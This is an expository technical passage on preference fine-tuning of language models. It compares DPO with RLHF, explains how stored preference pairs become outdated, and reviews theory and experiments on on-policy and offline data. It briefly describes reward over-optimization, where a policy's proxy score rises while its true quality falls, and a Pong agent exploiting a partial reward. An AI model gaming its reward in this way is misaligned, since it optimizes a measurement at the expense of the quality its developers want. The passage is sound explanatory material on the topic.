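# Old preference data versus freshly generated data in language model fine-tuning

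## Preference data and three ways they can go out of date

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. Developers take a model that can already answer questions and train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a judge has marked the better answer. The judge may be a person, a second model trained to score answers, or a language model asked to compare them. One widely used method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs only these pairs and doesn't require a scoring model or new text from the model being trained.

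A developer can train on preference pairs that someone else collected years earlier, with answers written by other models and labelled by other judges. The alternative is to have the current model write new answers, get those judged, and repeat as the model changes, which costs much more. Old pairs may train a model towards answers worse than those it now gives. If they do, a cheaper fix might be to keep the old answers and have a current judge relabel them. Whether old pairs cause this problem, and whether relabelling fixes it, depends on what has gone out of date.

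### Preference pairs and reward models

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers write this probability as $\pi(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response, and call the model a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning.

After pre-training a model on a large body of text, developers usually move on to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses, written by experts or by a stronger model, and train the policy to give those responses a higher probability. While SFT uses only examples to imitate, a preference pair contrasts a better and a worse response to the same prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a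 professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new deadline; the rejected one suggests saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. The prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ (for "winning") and the rejected response $y_l$ ("losing") make up one pair.

Comparisons replaced scores out of ten because people score inconsistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed this in early trials and found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

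The Bradley-Terry model makes room for that disagreement. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Zeng and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming a judge who perceives each reward with random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution,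 and picks the response whose reward looks larger. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predictions, which matters a great deal below.

A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden rewards. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new output layer that returns a single number, and its training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible:

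$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset.

### The KL penalty, and feedback collected in rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model without straying too far from its starting point:

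$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Training looks for the policy with the highest $J$, averaged over all prompts. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually the SFT checkpoint. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the output varied and holds the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, since people judged only the style.

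The subscript $y\sim\pi$ means that the policy generates new responses throughout training, so in classic RLHF the text it learns from is always fresh or nearly fresh. The reward model, however, goes out of date because it was trained on responses generated earlier. The first projects dealt with this by collecting more comparisons during training.

Christiano and colleagues, working with simulated robots and Atari games, found that a reward model trained only on comparisons from the start of training captured just part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. Ziegler and colleagues ran the same kind of test with language models, with mixed results. For summaries of Reddit posts, human labellers 71% of the time preferred the policy whose reward model had received new comparisons throughout training.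 For continuing a text in a cheerful or descriptive style, the new comparisons made practically no difference.

Repeated rounds then became part of the procedure. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy as steps that a developer can repeat. At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained reward models and policies roughly every week on new comparisons. Because their later models also had more data and better settings, they added a controlled test with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One held only the original comparisons, and the other drew equally from the original data, an intermediate batch and the newest policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained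 on the mixture. This is good evidence for adding newer comparisons, though a third of the mixture was still old data.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

In 2023 a piece of algebra made the rounds look optional. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the RLHF objective with neither a reward model nor sampling during training. The derivation begins with the fact that the objective has an exact solution. Move the KL penalty inside the average and divide by $-\beta$, and the problem becomes one of minimizing the divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

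$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response made more or less likely according to its reward. This formula is of little direct use because $Z(x)$, the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1, is a sum over every possible response.

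But one can read the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry depends only on the gap between two rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the judge's choice in terms of two policies. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, make the recorded labels as likely as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

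$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference, and $\beta$ times its logarithm acts as an implicit reward. At the start of training the two models are the same, so the log ratio is zero for both responses in a pair and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training multiplies the probability of the preferred response by $e^5$ (roughly 150) and divides that of the rejected response by the same factor. The margin between the implicit rewards is then 1, the implied probability of the labelled preference is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy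 has to move further from the reference to reach the same margin.

Each training step pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down. The weight on this update is large when the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks towards zero as the margin in favour of $y_w$ grows. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training that the loss depends only on this margin, so the preferred response can become less likely during training as long as the rejected one falls faster. This makes $y_w$ a looser target than an SFT demonstration.

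### Who wrote the responses, and when

The RLHF objective averages over responses that the policy generates. The DPO loss averages over the responses in $\mathcal{D}$, and its formula doesn't specify where they came from. Two sets of terms describe their source.

A response is *on-policy* if it comes from the model now in training, and *off-policy* if it comes from anything else, such as an earlier checkpoint, another model or a person. *Offline*, *semi-online* and *online* describe how often training refreshes the copy of the model that writes the responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) expresses this schedule as a number $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes. Offline training has $s=\infty$, so every response predates the first update. Online training has $s=1$. Anything between is semi-online, including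 iterative DPO, in which the model trains on a whole dataset before it writes a new one.

It is easy to confuse the source of a response with the schedule on which responses are collected, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. Suppose a developer has the starting model write two responses to every prompt, sends them all to a judge, and then trains without any further sampling. The dataset is offline, but at the first update it is also on-policy, because the policy is still the starting model. After a few hundred updates the policy has changed, so the same dataset is now off-policy. This is why Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment From Online AI Feedback*, call training on a fixed set "inevitably off-policy". *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*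 (2025) points out that the policy therefore learns from the reference model's text but has to continue its own once deployed. *SAIL* (2026) reports the same growing gap for image generators.

Rafailov and colleagues outline a DPO procedure that samples responses from the starting model. They add that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets, and they did so for two of their three tasks. Their summarization pairs came from a different but similarly trained model, and their dialogue pairs came from a large model whose identity they did not know. Such data are off-policy from the first update. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, they recommend SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, so that the reference policy more closely resembles the source model. This narrows the gap in style but adds no new responses to the dataset.

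Papers use "on-policy", "off-policy", "online" and "offline" loosely enough to mislead readers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) treats responses from a recent checkpoint as still on-policy. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "off-policy" for responses that the model wrote just before training and "offline" for those that came with the dataset. Bai and colleagues used "online" to mean that they trained a new model in each round, and noted that this usage was unusual. When two papers appear to disagree about on-policy data, it helps to check first where the responses in each came from.

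Fresh sampling returned to DPO in December 2023, when Xu, Lee and colleagues proposed Iterative DPO in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. Their method trains a model on the original pairs, uses it to generate four new responses per prompt, has a reward model pick the best and worst as a new pair, and trains again on the old and new pairs together. On the AlpacaFarm benchmark of general instructions, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 50.2% to 53.6%. The second round also added 20,000 prompts and a separate reward model, so the gain can't be attributed to fresh responses alone. Guo and colleagues used a language model to judge the current model's responses during training. Even so, in May 2024 *RLHF Workflow* described online DPO as largely unexplored compared with the offline form.

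*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents online DPO, with new pairs at every step, as a standard recipe. Offline training is still used, partly because it is cheaper. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes an offline method because repeated generation and labelling are expensive. Lambert's examples from late 2025 include Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which used a single offline preference stage, and Liquid AI's LFM2, which used semi-online data.

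### Three faults and three remedies

"Old data" can mean three different things, and a dataset may suffer from one of them without the others.

*Response mismatch* means that the stored responses differ from what the current model would write. The model might answer the student with a complete draft email, while both stored responses are a line or two of advice. DPO then adjusts the probabilities of texts that the model rarely produces, and it is an open question how far this training generalizes to the texts it does produce. Good responses can be mismatched too, such as those from a much stronger model.

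An *outclassed preferred response* is a stored preferred response that is worse than the current model's own answer. This can happen quickly. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with only 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue pairs, and GPT-4 rated its answers to held-out prompts above the dataset's preferred responses. The label on such a pair may still be correct. The polite reply to the professor is still better than the rude one, even if the model could now write something better than either.

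An *outdated label* is one that the current judge, rules or users would reverse. The two responses are still as good a sample as before, but the standard for judging them has changed, for instance because the old judge rewarded long answers and the developer now wants short ones. This differs from ordinary disagreement between judges, which makes labels noisy. If a label was a coin flip when it was collected, a new label from the same people would be just as noisy.

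A developer whose preference pairs may be out of date can reuse them unchanged, rescore them by keeping the responses and replacing the labels with those of a current judge, or regenerate them by sampling new responses from the current model and having a current judge label those.

| Fault | Reuse unchanged | Rescoring | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response mismatch | no | no | yes |
| Outclassed preferred response | no | no | yes |
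| Outdated label | no | yes | yes |

*Which remedy can in principle cure which fault.*

Rescoring can reverse a label or show that two responses are too close in quality to rank and the pair should be dropped, but it can't supply a better response. If both stored responses are poor, a new judge can only pick the less poor one. A judge that gives scores could show that both fall short of the current model's level, but only by comparing them with something the current model has written, which means the developer already has to generate responses.

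The column for regeneration needs two qualifications. First, it assumes a current judge, but many online methods generate new responses at every step and score them with the same frozen reward model, so the labels on fresh text may be outdated. Second, a model's own samples are limited by its ability. Zhao and colleagues note that off-policy data can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce, so a developer who discards old pairs written by a stronger model loses examples that regeneration will not replace.

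The table also doesn't show how much harm each fault does, and for outclassed responses the DPO derivation gives reasons both for reassurance and for concern. A correct comparison between two mediocre answers remains correct when better answers exist. In the exact solution $\pi^*$, a better answer that appears in no pair receives more weight than either of them, so nothing there pulls the policy back towards mediocrity. The gradient is more concerning, because when a training step makes a stored winner more likely, other responses must become less likely. These include the rejected answer, but may also include better answers that the dataset does not contain. DPO would find the exact solution if the pairs determined the reward of every response. Whether they do depends on coverage, meaning how well the stored responses represent those that a good policy would write.

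## What theory predicts for training on fixed responses

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.05 each and C a probability of 0.90. Every pair in the dataset compares A with B, and A wins. The DPO loss depends only on how much the ratio of A's probability to B's has changed from the reference, so policies that behave quite differently can have the same loss.

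| | A | B | C | Gain of A over B | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.04 |
| Policy 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.08 |
| Policy 3 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 9 | 2.09 |

*Three policies with the same DPO loss (0.59 when β is 0.1).*

Under policy 2, the model writes C even more often than before and the winner, A, less often. Under policy 3, it writes C only a tenth of the time. If C is the best of the three responses, policy 2 is an improvement and policy 3 makes the model much worse, and the reverse is true if C is the worst. The dataset does not determine which policy training produces, so the result depends on where training starts and on how the network generalizes from A and B to C.

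Fresh samples would answer this question quickly, because if the developer drew two responses per prompt from the starting model, 18% of the pairs would compare C with A or B, and only 0.5% would compare A with B.

### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this problem into a theorem. They assume that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset, and they measure coverage by the largest ratio

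$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

A small $C$ means that the reference also generates, fairly often, nearly everything the policy $\pi$ generates. *Global* coverage requires a single $C$ that holds for every possible policy. *Local* coverage requires it only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF.

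The counterexample for DPO also has three responses, but the reference gives the third a probability of zero. Suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of the other two by only 0.01 each. With $\beta = 0.1$, each of these responses then gets $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of its correct probability. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the other 10% goes to the third response. Because the reference gives that response zero probability, the KL divergence is now infinite and the RLHF objective $J$ is minus infinity, even though the implicit reward is nearly right for everything in the dataset.

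RLHF avoids this because it applies the KL penalty to the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, moving away from the reference can raise the average score by at most $2R'$. The penalty can't exceed that gain, or the policy would have done better by staying at the reference, so the KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. This bound depends on bounded scores, which developers get by clipping or normalizing them. DPO's implicit reward is a log ratio and has no such bound. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail on the same example if its reward model's scores were unbounded.

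The theorems also bound how far each method falls short of the best policy. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference's responses, the shortfall is at most on the order of $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for RLHF. For a language model, the DPO bound is too large to be informative. $C_{\text{global}}$ covers every possible policy, including one that always writes the reference's least likely response, so it is at least the number of possible responses, which is about $10^{470}$ for 100-token responses and a 50,000-token vocabulary. $C_{\text{local}}$ is smaller, but Song and colleagues point out that it can still be enormous, because a modest KL divergence allows very large ratios on rare responses. The result is therefore more useful for ranking the two methods than for predicting how badly DPO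 will do.

The "online" method in this theorem uses fresh text but no new preferences, since its reward model learned from the same old pairs. To test the effect of fresh text without labels, Song and colleagues built Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to the old pairs and uses unlabelled samples from the current policy to compute the KL penalty. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, its win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still did worse than full RLHF, so the KL penalty seems to account for only part of the advantage.

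Counting every string as a separate response is also too strict, since a network that learns about one response learns something about similar ones. Song and colleagues illustrate this with responses that have two features. Response 1 has only the first feature, response 3 has only the second, and response 2 has half of each. The dataset covers only responses 1 and 2. (The weights printed in their example make the unseen response the worst of the three, so I swap them here to fit the argument.)

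If the first feature is worth 1 and the second 10, the rewards of the three responses are 1, 5.5 and 10. Comparing responses 1 and 2 is enough to show that the second feature is worth more. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives each response a probability of one third, DPO raises the probability of the unseen response 3 to 99%, and both stored responses become less likely, including the preferred one.

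In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 shared features, both DPO and RLHF raised the probability of the best response, which appeared in no preference pair. When the responses shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality. A correct comparison between two mediocre answers can therefore teach a model to write a better third answer, provided that the features that make one of the two better also make the third better.

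### How each round improves the next

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the dataset. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study how coverage changes when the newest policy generates each batch of responses. In each round, the next policy is the one that minimizes the DPO loss on a batch of $n$ newly labelled pairs, and the reference policy stays the same.

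The proof covers policies of the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ holds their weights. Coverage here concerns the features. If the current policy's responses hardly vary in some feature, then comparing them reveals little about what that feature is worth. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the target among policies whose weights lie within a distance $r$ of the target's. It equals 1 at the target and can grow as fast as $e^{2r}$. Leaving out a condition on step size, one round changes the distance as follows:

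$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{a\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

The factor $a$ includes constants, the number of features and logarithmic terms. If the batch is large enough to bring the policy closer to the target, $C$ falls, and the next batch of the same size is more informative. Kim and colleagues call this the *coverage improvement principle*.

In an invented example with a starting distance of 3, worst-case growth of $e^{2r}$, and $n = 200a$, the distance falls to 1.42, 0.29, 0.09 and 0.08 over four rounds. If the starting model had written all four batches, the final distance would be 0.71, and reaching 0.08 would take more than 80 times as many pairs.

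The general result has the same shape. Once the batch size passes a threshold of order $C(R)$, where $R$ is the initial distance, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the target, the number of pairs needed is of order

$$\text{offline: } \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: } \frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2} + C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

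again leaving out logarithmic factors. The offline figure is a worst-case lower bound for any method that learns only from the starting model's responses, so a cleverer loss function can't beat it. If another model wrote the responses, that model's coverage takes the place of $C(R)$. On-policy training has to pay for the initial coverage too, but only about once per round. It offers little help if the starting model almost never writes anything useful.

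The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a target policy that the model can represent, and a judge who labels according to the true reward. With any other judge, the policy converges to that judge's preferences. Kim and colleagues also warn against replacing the reference with the latest policy in every round. If each round finds its exact optimum, $K$ rounds multiply the effect of the reward by $K$, and the policy eventually collapses onto the highest-scoring response.

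Their paper also has a result that favours fixed data. If half of each batch comes from a carefully designed distribution of prompts and responses, two rounds are enough and the bound no longer depends on the initial coverage. A developer could prepare that half before training. But the design requires knowing the features and choosing responses that vary in every relevant direction, and existing preference datasets were not built this way.

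### When the model can't fit every comparison

Training on fixed responses can do worse than training on fresh ones even when coverage is perfect. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods with unlimited data and exact optimization, so training can go wrong only if a model cannot represent what it should learn.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the best policy | Result |
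|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| yes | no | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and online DPO may not close the gap |
| no | yes | DPO reaches the best policy, and RLHF may not |
| no | no | If both can represent the same rewards, RLHF and DPO tie and online DPO can beat them; otherwise either can win |

*When reward-model training and DPO coincide, according to Shi and colleagues.*

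Their example of online DPO beating offline DPO belongs in the last row. Three responses have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy being trained has one parameter, $x$, between −4 and 4, and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{x/2}$, $e^{-x/2}$ and 1, respectively. The worst response always ranks between the other two, so the policy can't put all three in the right order.

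In offline training, every pair is equally common. The comparisons that the best response wins push $x$ up, while the middling response's win over the worst pushes it down. Training settles at about $x = 1.5$, where the model writes the best response 59% of the time. With online sampling, the policy writes the middling response less often as $x$ rises, so the comparison that pushes $x$ down becomes rare. As a result, $x$ climbs to its limit of 4, the best response reaches 87%, and the average reward rises from 15.8 to 21.0. Fresh sampling helped even though the offline labels in this example were exact, unlimited and spread over every response. It did so by focusing the policy's limited capacity on the comparisons that mattered for what it now wrote.

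A small change to the rewards removes the benefit. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, the two good responses pull $x$ equally in opposite directions, and offline DPO stays at $x = 0$. So does online DPO, even with a sampler designed to make it behave more like RLHF. RLHF moves $x$ to a limit and cuts the probability of the worst response from 33% to 12%, because it maximizes the average reward and doesn't need to rank every pair correctly.

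Shi and colleagues found matching patterns in small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they weakened the reward model instead.

### Judging may be easier than writing

When a reward model trained on the old pairs labels the new responses, sampling more text can't add information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optima when the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards, regardless of the data's coverage. In practice, online training usually performs better, and the paper investigates why.

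One study trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts with offline and online DPO, using the same preference pairs, starting checkpoint, loss and settings for both. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the old pairs picked the best and the worst as a new pair. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from online training. A round of online training with no additional human labels also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO.

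Several explanations fit these results poorly. Both methods used the same regularizer, so weaker control of the KL divergence could not account for the whole gap. Nearly tripling the data with new prompts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that extra samples help by making optimization easier. Tang and colleagues concluded from experiments with a simulated judge that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply that this does not explain how the samples help when their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data.

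In one of their tests, they built a dataset in which the SFT model had written every response and GPT-4o had supplied the labels. Online DPO starting from that SFT model did about as well as offline DPO, since it amounted to relabelling the same kind of text with a reward model. Online DPO starting from the finished DPO policy still improved results, so in this experiment new responses helped once the policy had moved away from the model that wrote the old ones.

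They favour the explanation that judging is often easier than writing. In a maze, for example, a good reward model only has to learn that routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all others, while a policy trained directly must learn which way to turn at every point. Training a reward model narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, and reinforcement learning then finds one of them. DPO searches among all policies, so it needs more data to find a good one.

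Shi and colleagues show mathematically that a reward that depends on a few features can require a policy that depends on many, because the probability the policy gives an early token has to reflect how good the possible continuations are. In their two-token example with $d$ features, $k$ of which affect the reward, the reward model's error after $n$ comparisons is of order $k\log d/n$, compared with $d/n$ for DPO. If 50 of 1,000 features affect the reward, the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants.

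The evidence from summarization is consistent with this account but indirect. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards, and reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good as policy-sized ones at picking the best of several summaries. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. If they are right, old comparisons contain more usable information than DPO extracts, and the policy can learn that information from a reward model only if the reward model scores new responses.

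### When online DPO approaches RLHF

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, describe the difference between the methods in terms of which responses count. They interpret DPO as pursuing the RLHF objective on the two responses in each labelled pair, while RLHF pursues it on everything the policy might write. For a given prompt, the difference between the two objectives is a sum over the responses that appear in no pair:

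$$\sum_{y\,\notin\,\text{pairs}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y)\big)$$

In the example with A, B and C, this sum contains only the term for C, which carries 90% of the weight under policy 1. If the current policy keeps generating new pairs, every response it can produce eventually appears in one, and the difference shrinks to zero. Online DPO then has the same implicit objective as RLHF and inherits any errors of the reward model that labels the pairs.

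This derivation gives every pair of covered responses equal weight, whereas real on-policy sampling produces likely pairs far more often. That unequal weighting made online DPO succeed in Shi and colleagues' example, so predictions of which policy training will reach must account for it. Shi and colleagues obtain a related result without equal weights. With their special sampler, the gradient of online DPO approximates that of RLHF when the implicit reward is already close to the true one, and the approximation gets worse as rewards grow.

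Experiments by He and colleagues on Anthropic's dialogue pairs support the comparison. With the same reward model, online DPO and RLHF reached nearly the same scores at each KL divergence. But offline DPO won 84.3% of comparisons with the SFT model and online DPO won 81.7%, so fresh responses didn't guarantee an advantage over old ones. When the online policies moved far enough from the reference, their implicit rewards matched held-out human labels less than half the time.

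### Do improbable responses produce a gradient?

A stronger claim against old data is that DPO can't learn from a preferred response that the reference would almost never write. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, make it in a paper on models that answer questions about images. The weight on each DPO update depends on $\rho_\theta$, the ratio of policy to reference probability:

$$\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)\big)$$

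Zhang and colleagues let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)$ go to zero. The ratio for $y_w$ then goes to infinity, so the weight goes to zero and the gradient vanishes.

This holds only if $\pi_\theta(y_w)$ stays fixed while the reference probability falls. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the ratio is 1 and the weight is one half, however improbable the response is. The rest of the gradient doesn't vanish either. If the policy is a softmax over whole responses, the update raises the score of $y_w$ and lowers the score of $y_l$ by amounts that don't depend on their probabilities.

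Tiny probabilities are also normal for all but very short text. If a model gives each token of its own response a probability of 0.4, a 100-token response has a probability of about $10^{-40}$. Taken literally, the claim would also rule out learning from the model's own responses.

A weaker claim still holds, which is that DPO can reach a low loss on a pair with little direct effect on what the model writes if the preferred response is very unlikely under the model. Shared features may still carry what it learns over to other responses. Suppose the preferred response comes from another source and has 100 tokens with an average probability of 0.1, which gives the whole response a probability of $10^{-100}$. Training would have to raise its log-probability by about 139 to make it as likely as one of the model's own answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on the pair's gradient is already below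 1% after a rise of 50, even if the rejected response's probability hasn't changed. The gradient therefore fades long before the model would write anything like the stored response.

If the developer first fine-tunes the policy on the preferred responses but keeps the older model as the reference, the policy may already rank the pair as labelled, so the weight can be small from the start. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the trained policy can never produce a response that the reference gives zero probability. That is true of the exact RLHF solution, but Song and colleagues' counterexample shows that DPO doesn't enforce it.

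### A fixed reward and exact optimization

All of these theorems assume that the true reward doesn't change. Under that assumption, labels may be noisy but don't become outdated, and the noise averages out with enough data. Rescoring the old responses can then correct only noise or an earlier judge's errors. Changing preferences require a different theory, one that allows the true reward to change.

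The proofs also idealize training. Swamy and colleagues and Shi and colleagues compare the optima of the methods, and Kim and colleagues assume that every round finds the exact minimum of its loss. A real DPO run stops after a limited number of passes over the data. How those updates affect better, unseen answers depends on the network and the optimizer, and separate theory on the quality of preferred responses addresses only part of that question. The theorems also don't provide a coverage constant for any real dataset, so a developer can't use them to predict how many updates a batch of responses will remain useful for.

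## Experiments with a simulated true judge

No one can observe the true reward that the theorems assume, so researchers cannot directly measure how much fixed data worsens the result of a training run. Paying people to rate every checkpoint of every run is too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the people with a large reward model, the "gold" model, and treats its scores as the truth. A second reward model, the proxy, learns from a limited set of the gold model's labels. The policy trains against the proxy, and the gold model scores the policy throughout training.

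Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies between 3 million and 3 billion. During training the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This decline is called over-optimization. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

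where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and any further training makes the policy worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to offline methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The position of the peak also depends on how many comparisons the proxy learned from, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

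A single checkpoint can make a method look bad because training stopped too early or ran past the peak in true quality. Plotting the whole curve of true quality against KL divergence for each method is fairer, because it shows which method is better at the same divergence.

### Fixed pairs with perfect labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used four public datasets: OpenAI's summary comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and Chat Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers side by side. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold model on the original labels, then used it to relabel every pair. Both arms of the experiment started from these relabelled pairs.

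| | Offline arm | Online arm |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | the two stored in the dataset | two new ones from the current policy |
| Labels | from the gold model | from a 770-million-parameter proxy trained on the gold labels |
| Policy | 770 million parameters | 770 million parameters |
| Loss | IPO | IPO |
| Settings | several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths | one fixed configuration |

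*The two arms of the main experiment by Tang and colleagues.*

The loss comes from identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

DPO always rewards a larger margin between the two responses, whereas IPO aims for a fixed one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss reaches its minimum when training has made the preferred response about 150 times more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference. (The paper's main text prints the target in a way that would reverse the effect of $\beta$; this is the version in its appendix.)

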